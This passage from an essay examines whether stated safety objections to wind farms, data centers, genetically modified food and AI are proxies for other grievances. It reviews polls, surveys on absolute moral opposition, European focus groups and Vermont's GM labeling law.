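False claims about wind farms have also spread well beyond the people who campaign against them. Kevin Winter, Matthew Hornsey and their colleagues surveyed about 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Australia for *Public Agreement with Misinformation about Wind Farms* (2024). More than a quarter agreed with at least half of the false or misleading claims they read. People who believed one claim tended to believe others on different subjects, and the best predictor of agreement was a general tendency to believe in conspiracies. This looks like a halo effect, or at least a worldview that makes many claims plausible. Correcting one claim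 would probably change little for these people, though they would be sincere about each one.

People can hold false beliefs about infrasound from wind turbines and still be right that a developer kept its plans secret. Advocates of wind power have nonetheless been tempted to attribute all opposition to misinformation. In the 1990s, the director of the British Wind Energy Association blamed the controversy largely on misinformation from groups that wanted to stop wind energy. The Rainey Center now says much the same about opposition to data centers.

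### Where data centers differ

NIMBYism can explain local opposition only among people who generally favor what is being built. Wind power had general support, but data centers have lost most of theirs. In Change Research's polls, support for building data centers across the country fell by 29 points between March 2025 and April 2026, and support for building one locally fell by 26. If people had simply realized that data centers might be coming to their own towns, local support should have fallen much further than general support.

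The April figures also limit how many opponents could be NIMBYs. If everyone who favors a local data center also favors building them elsewhere, then 11% of people favor them in general but not nearby (36% in favor nationally minus 25% in favor locally). Since 65% opposed a local data center, at most about one opponent in six fits the NIMBY pattern. Some of that 11% will be undecided about a local data center, not opposed to one, and others will be qualified supporters or place-protectors.

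A silent majority doesn't explain the opposition either, since random polls and secret ballots have gone the same way as public meetings.

The findings on process are more likely to carry over to data centers. Secret deals between developers and local officials lack the openness that Firestone and colleagues found important. It is less clear whether neighbors will get used to data centers as many have to turbines, since people who live near a data center view its effects about as negatively as everyone else does.

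## Genetically modified food: risk talk and moral objection

Opponents of nuclear plants and wind farms often live near them. Genetically modified (GM) food isn't something built near people's homes, so NIMBYism can't explain why so many people dislike it. Scientists make GM crops by adding or altering genes in the laboratory, for example to help a plant resist insects or survive a weedkiller. American farmers began planting them widely in the mid-1990s with little public argument. In Europe, activists tore up field trials, and by 1999 British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

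Much of the public argument was about whether the food was safe. Most scientists thought it was. In a survey that the Pew Research Center published in 2015, 88% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science said GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. The two groups differed more on this than on any other issue in the survey.

Safety was also the question officials were prepared to discuss. European regulators approved GM crops after assessing their risks to health and the environment. A government that wanted to ban an approved crop could use a "safeguard clause", but it had to cite new evidence of such a risk. Eight governments had used the clause by 2015. A farm minister who disliked seed patents, or the influence of the seed company Monsanto, had to argue about risks such as allergies or harm to insects.

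### A test for absolute opposition

If people oppose GM food because they think it's dangerous, good enough evidence of its safety and benefits should change their minds. In *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) asked Americans whether it would. They were looking for *absolute opposition*, meaning opposition that people say they would maintain whatever the risks and benefits. Many people oppose buying and selling human organs in this way, even if a market would save lives.

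In 2013, Scott and colleagues surveyed 859 adults online, in a sample that matched the population on age, gender and income. Participants agreed or disagreed with statements about genetically engineering plants and animals. The researchers counted anyone who disagreed with "I do not oppose this" as an opponent, and counted opponents as absolute if they also agreed that "This should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". After they excluded 56 people who contradicted themselves, 64% of the remaining participants were opponents, and 71% of the opponents were absolute.

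Participants also read four short stories, including one about a woman who eats tomatoes that scientists have modified to stay fresh longer, and rated their disgust from 1 to 9.

| | Share of the sample | Average disgust |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 36% | 2.6 |
| Opponents who might weigh risks and benefits | 19% | 4.4 |
| Absolute opponents | 46% | 5.5 |

Absolute opponents were also more easily disgusted by things unrelated to GM food. Once the researchers accounted for disgust, anger didn't distinguish them from other opponents. When the researchers asked the same questions about fishing that kills dolphins, anger distinguished absolute opponents from other opponents, but disgust didn't.

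Scott and colleagues concluded that many opponents of GM food wouldn't respond to arguments about risks and benefits. If so, safety was a proxy grievance for much of the public, and probably a rationalization, since people who find a food repellent may sincerely believe it is dangerous. Dislike of big companies can't fully explain the opposition either, because people also opposed GM crops that nonprofits developed for poor countries, such as "golden rice", which contains a source of vitamin A.

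In a pilot study of 355 people, some participants saw ten arguments for GM food before the test and the rest saw them afterward. Of those who saw the arguments first, 29% were absolute opponents, compared with 35% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample was so small that the arguments could also have reduced absolute opposition by about 16 percentage points. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that arguments don't work.

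### Whether the answers mean what they seem to

Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, argued that people who agree with the "no matter how great the benefits" statement don't mean it literally. They gave the example of child prostitution, which almost everyone would say should be illegal no matter how great the benefits, but because it harms children. In the same way, a man who believes that GM food causes cancer may be unable to imagine a version with great benefits and hardly any risk. He agrees with the statement because of the cancer, so his stated reason is also his real reason.

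Gray and Schein reanalyzed the survey data to test whether absolute opponents really ignored consequences. Perceived risk predicted support for government restrictions on GM food slightly better among absolute opponents (a coefficient of 0.56) than among other opponents (0.41). If absolute opponents ignored consequences, perceived risk should have had little to do with their support. Among absolute opponents, disgust predicted almost nothing once the regression included perceived risk and anger.

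Scott and colleagues rejected both the claim that their data contained no absolutism and the comparison between risk and disgust. They had argued in the original paper that disgust shapes what people believe about risk. If so, a regression attributes some of disgust's effect to perceived risk. The correlation can't settle the argument, because a halo effect would also produce it. An opponent of genetically modified food may also have both a moral objection and a belief that the food causes cancer, each sufficient on its own, and then both groups of researchers would be partly right about her.

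The test has since classed an even larger share of opponents in Europe as absolute. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin surveyed 1,599 people in the United States, France and Germany, and classed 93% of French opponents and 87% of German ones as absolute. Yet in a 2019 talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, they reported that opposition responds to arguments that address the moral objection. People whom such arguments persuade weren't absolute in the strict sense, even if no study of toxicity would have changed their minds. The test therefore seems better at finding people whom safety evidence is unlikely to persuade than at showing why.

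### Disgust or fear

The emotion behind opposition to GM food helps show whether safety concerns are a proxy. If people are afraid of GM food, talk of danger describes their feelings fairly directly, but if they are disgusted by it, that talk stands in for another objection.

Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, argued that fear explained absolute opposition to GM food better than disgust did. They didn't dispute that many opponents held absolute views, but they pointed out that people call almost anything they dislike "disgusting". They asked 130 students at the University of Pennsylvania to imagine seven unpleasant events, such as stepping on dog poop or seeing a cockroach run across the floor. The students took two surveys three weeks apart. In one, they rated how disgusting each event was, and in the other, they rated specific reactions, including gagging and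 feeling "creeped out". Three weeks after the second survey, they answered questions about GM food in what looked like an unrelated study of political attitudes.

| Reaction to the unpleasant events | Correlation with absolute opposition to GM food |
|---|---|
| Finding them "disgusting" | 0.25 |
| Nausea, gagging and loss of appetite | 0.03 |
| Feeling "creeped out" | 0.25 |
| Wanting to run away | 0.00 |

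Students who were easily creeped out were more opposed to GM food than other students, but students who gagged easily were not. When the researchers asked 42 of the students what being creeped out felt like, 35 chose "nervous/uneasy". The students who opposed GM food also tended to oppose nuclear power and stem cell research, neither of which involves eating anything.

The case that fear drives opposition has its own weaknesses. Wanting to run away is a more obvious sign of fear than feeling creeped out, but it didn't predict opposition at all. The survey also asked whether there should be "restrictions" on GM food no matter how great the benefits, not whether it should be illegal, so someone who wants ordinary safety testing for every new food could agree without being an absolute opponent.

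In 2018, two of the original researchers replied with new evidence that people respond to GM food with disgust more than fear. Royzman's group answered that the main feelings were worry and suspicion, and that hardly anyone felt disgust. The disagreement is partly about what "disgust" means, and it remains unresolved. Suspicion deserves more attention than it got, because it is usually directed at people rather than at food.

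### What Europeans asked in focus groups

A survey item like "no matter how great the benefits" gives people no room to explain their answers. Marris, Wynne and colleagues gave people more room in 55 focus groups, which they ran in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain between 1998 and 2000 for *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (2001). The European Commission funded the project, known as PABE. Brian Wynne, who had interviewed the Cumbrian sheep farmers, was one of its leaders.

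People in the groups asked why anyone needed GM food, who would benefit from it, who had decided to develop it, and why they had heard about it only after it was on sale. They also asked who would be responsible if something went wrong, and doubted that companies and officials would admit a mistake. Many brought up mad cow disease, because British officials had spent years assuring people that beef was safe.

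Regulators and companies often assumed that people rejected GM food because they didn't understand it or because the media had misled them. Marris and colleagues called this assumption a myth. Most participants knew little about genetics, but learning more biology wouldn't have answered their questions, which were mainly about how institutions behave. Inf'OGM's *EUROPE* (2002), a notice from a French group that follows the issue, reports that Wynne traced the conflict to how institutions were handling GM food, not to the technology. It also reports that Marris found most people unconvinced by the benefits of the GM products then on offer.

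Only some of these concerns were about safety. A woman who asks who profits from GM soybeans is asking about fairness, and safety data won't answer her question. A woman who asks whether the company would report an allergic reaction is asking about safety, but her concern depends on her opinion of the company, just as Nevadans judged the nuclear waste repository by who would run it. Officials who separated "real" risks from all other objections would have wrongly treated the second woman's question as unrelated to safety.

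Participants who asked about benefits don't sound like absolute opponents, to whom benefits shouldn't matter. *Biotechnology and the European public*, which analyzed a large survey from November 1999, also found Europeans increasingly opposed to GM food but still in favor of medical and environmental uses of biotechnology. They were unwilling to accept the risks where they saw no real benefit or saw a genuine moral problem. The two kinds of evidence may differ partly because people tend to qualify their views in a long conversation, which they can't do by ticking a box.

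Focus groups can't show how many Europeans asked any of these questions, and one talkative participant can steer a group toward a topic. Wynne had reached a similar conclusion about the sheep farmers years earlier, so he may have been more inclined than others to hear complaints about institutions.

### Labels in Vermont

Some people in the focus groups complained that nobody had given them a choice. Labels provide some choice without changing the food, so they are a useful test. If people object only to what GM food might do to their bodies, a label shouldn't make them less opposed, and might alarm them.

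Vermont required labels on GM food from July 1, 2016. A federal law replaced the requirement 27 days later, according to the Institute of Food Technologists' *Labeling may decrease opposition to genetically engineered food*. In *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018) compared attitudes in Vermont with those nationwide before and after Vermont's requirement took effect, using answers from more than 7,800 people between 2014 and 2017.

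They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest. Suppose average opposition on a five-point scale fell from 3.4 to 3.0 in Vermont while it rose from 3.5 to 3.6 nationally:

effect of labels = (3.0 − 3.4) − (3.6 − 3.5) = −0.5

These figures are invented, but the real changes went in the same directions. Kolodinsky and Lusk estimated that labeling reduced opposition by 19%. That is a change on a scale, not the share of opponents who changed sides. Alliance for Science's *Labeling decreases opposition toward GMOs, study finds* (2018) quotes Lusk as saying he had worried that shoppers would read the labels as warnings. The result went against his expectation, which makes wishful analysis less likely.

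The subtraction works only if opinion in Vermont would have followed the national trend without the law, which is doubtful for several reasons. Purdue University's *Labeling decreases opposition to genetically engineered food* (2018) explains that the two surveys asked different questions. Vermonters rated how much they supported or opposed GM food, while the national sample rated how concerned they were about it. These ratings could change at different rates even if attitudes in both groups changed at the same rate. Campaigners in Vermont had also just won, so residents may have been hearing fewer warnings about GM food. And 27 days is a short time for labels to change opinion, although some companies, including General Mills and Campbell's, kept labeling voluntarily. Those companies sell food across the country, so some people in the national sample probably saw labels too, which would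 make the estimate too small.

If the effect is real, control is a plausible explanation. Lack of control was part of dread in the nuclear studies, so a shopper who can avoid GM food may worry less about it even if she never avoids it. There is a hint of this in the survey by Scott and colleagues, where in three of the four stories people were more disgusted when the character ate GM food without knowing it. The researchers suspected that readers blamed the seller for deceiving her. But familiarity could also explain the change in Vermont. Shoppers who found the label on a soup they had eaten for years may have decided it couldn't be very dangerous.

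### Asking the same question about AI

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, which Yoel Inbar also worked on, applies the test for absolute opposition to AI, using surveys of representative samples of Americans. Between 6% and 44% opposed AI, depending on the use. Most opponents said that its risks and benefits wouldn't change their view, that the amount of it didn't matter, and that it would be wrong even where everyone accepted it. An earlier version of the paper found this pattern for three of the four uses it covered: AI art, AI companions and legal AI.

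The study also found that people who object to AI on moral grounds typically justify their view in practical terms. This is some of the closest evidence yet for proxy grievances about AI, since the reasons people gave don't match the ones they said would matter. The researchers later gave some of the same people a task that AI could help with. People used AI 42% less for each standard deviation higher they had scored on moral opposition up to 573 days earlier, so their answers reflected more than a passing mood.

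Gray and Schein's objection also applies here. Someone who thinks AI art robs illustrators may say she'd oppose it whatever the benefits because she can't imagine it without that harm. Her practical and moral reasons would then be the same. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* originally concluded that people's moral attitude comes before their reasons, because a single underlying attitude best explained their opinions of all the uses. But a shared worry about jobs or a general distrust of AI companies could also explain that pattern. The newer version concludes only that resistance to AI is partly moral.

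Other evidence suggests that people object to particular uses. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) notes that people may welcome AI that assists radiologists but strongly oppose AI that makes treatment decisions by itself. To measure principled opposition to autonomous weapons, *Beyond Killer Robots* had people rate statements, including one that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. None of the statements specified that the weapons worked well, so some people who agreed may have been worried about malfunctions.

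People who hold absolute moral objections to AI also seem too few to explain the whole backlash against data centers. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht stressed that people who moralize AI are a minority, however loud, in his introduction to *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), an essay by the researcher Oldemburgo de Mello.

Pollsters could ask people who oppose an AI data center and cite its water use the same question, whether it should be illegal no matter how great the benefits and how minor the risks. They would also need to ask opponents of something unrelated to AI, such as a landfill. Suppose 60% of the data center's opponents agreed. If 55% of the landfill's opponents agreed too, the question would mostly be measuring how firmly people say no. If only 15% did, objections to AI itself would be a better explanation. The question should also name the harm, for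 example by asking people to suppose that the data center used no water and lowered everyone's bills, and the survey should check whether they could imagine this.

*Why (not) use AI?* (2025) offers a way to avoid guessing at people's reasons. In its surveys, respondents say whether a particular AI system should be developed, and then under what circumstances they would switch their answer. A resident who would switch if the data center used recycled water has named a condition that a developer can meet. One who writes "never" has come close to stating absolute opposition, although she might still think the data center will ruin the water supply whatever the developer promises.

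### When safety is the only reason that counts

Vermont's labels also show how the law can turn other concerns into claims about safety. In 1994, the state passed a law requiring labels on milk from cows treated with a genetically engineered growth hormone. When dairy companies sued, Vermont argued that consumers wanted to know, and didn't claim to be protecting anyone's health. In 1996, a federal appeals court blocked the law, holding that "consumer curiosity alone is not a strong enough state interest". Legislators listed public health and food safety among the purposes of the later law on GM food, along with the environment, religious practice and the prevention of deception.

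Some of those legislators surely did worry about health. But the state had learned from the court that wanting to know what is in one's food would count for little without a claim about danger, much as California had learned to defend its nuclear ban on economic grounds.

In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel found that six European countries' bans on approved GM products broke trade rules because the governments hadn't based them on proper risk assessments. In 2015, the European Union let its members keep GM crops out of their fields for reasons other than safety, including land use, farm policy and the economic effects on farmers. At first, a government could ask the seed company to exclude its territory without giving any reason. More than half of the 28 members did so for all or part of their land within months, which suggests that at least some of those governments had been using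 safety arguments in place of other objections.

Rules like these also mislead the officials who apply them. If officials can consider only safety objections, people will raise safety objections, and the officials will commission more safety studies. When opposition continues, they may conclude that the public is irrational, although nobody has answered the questions about who benefits and who decides. Counting the safety claims made under such rules overstates how many people are mainly worried about safety. Similarly, the number of water complaints at data center hearings may overstate how many speakers would be satisfied by a dry cooler.
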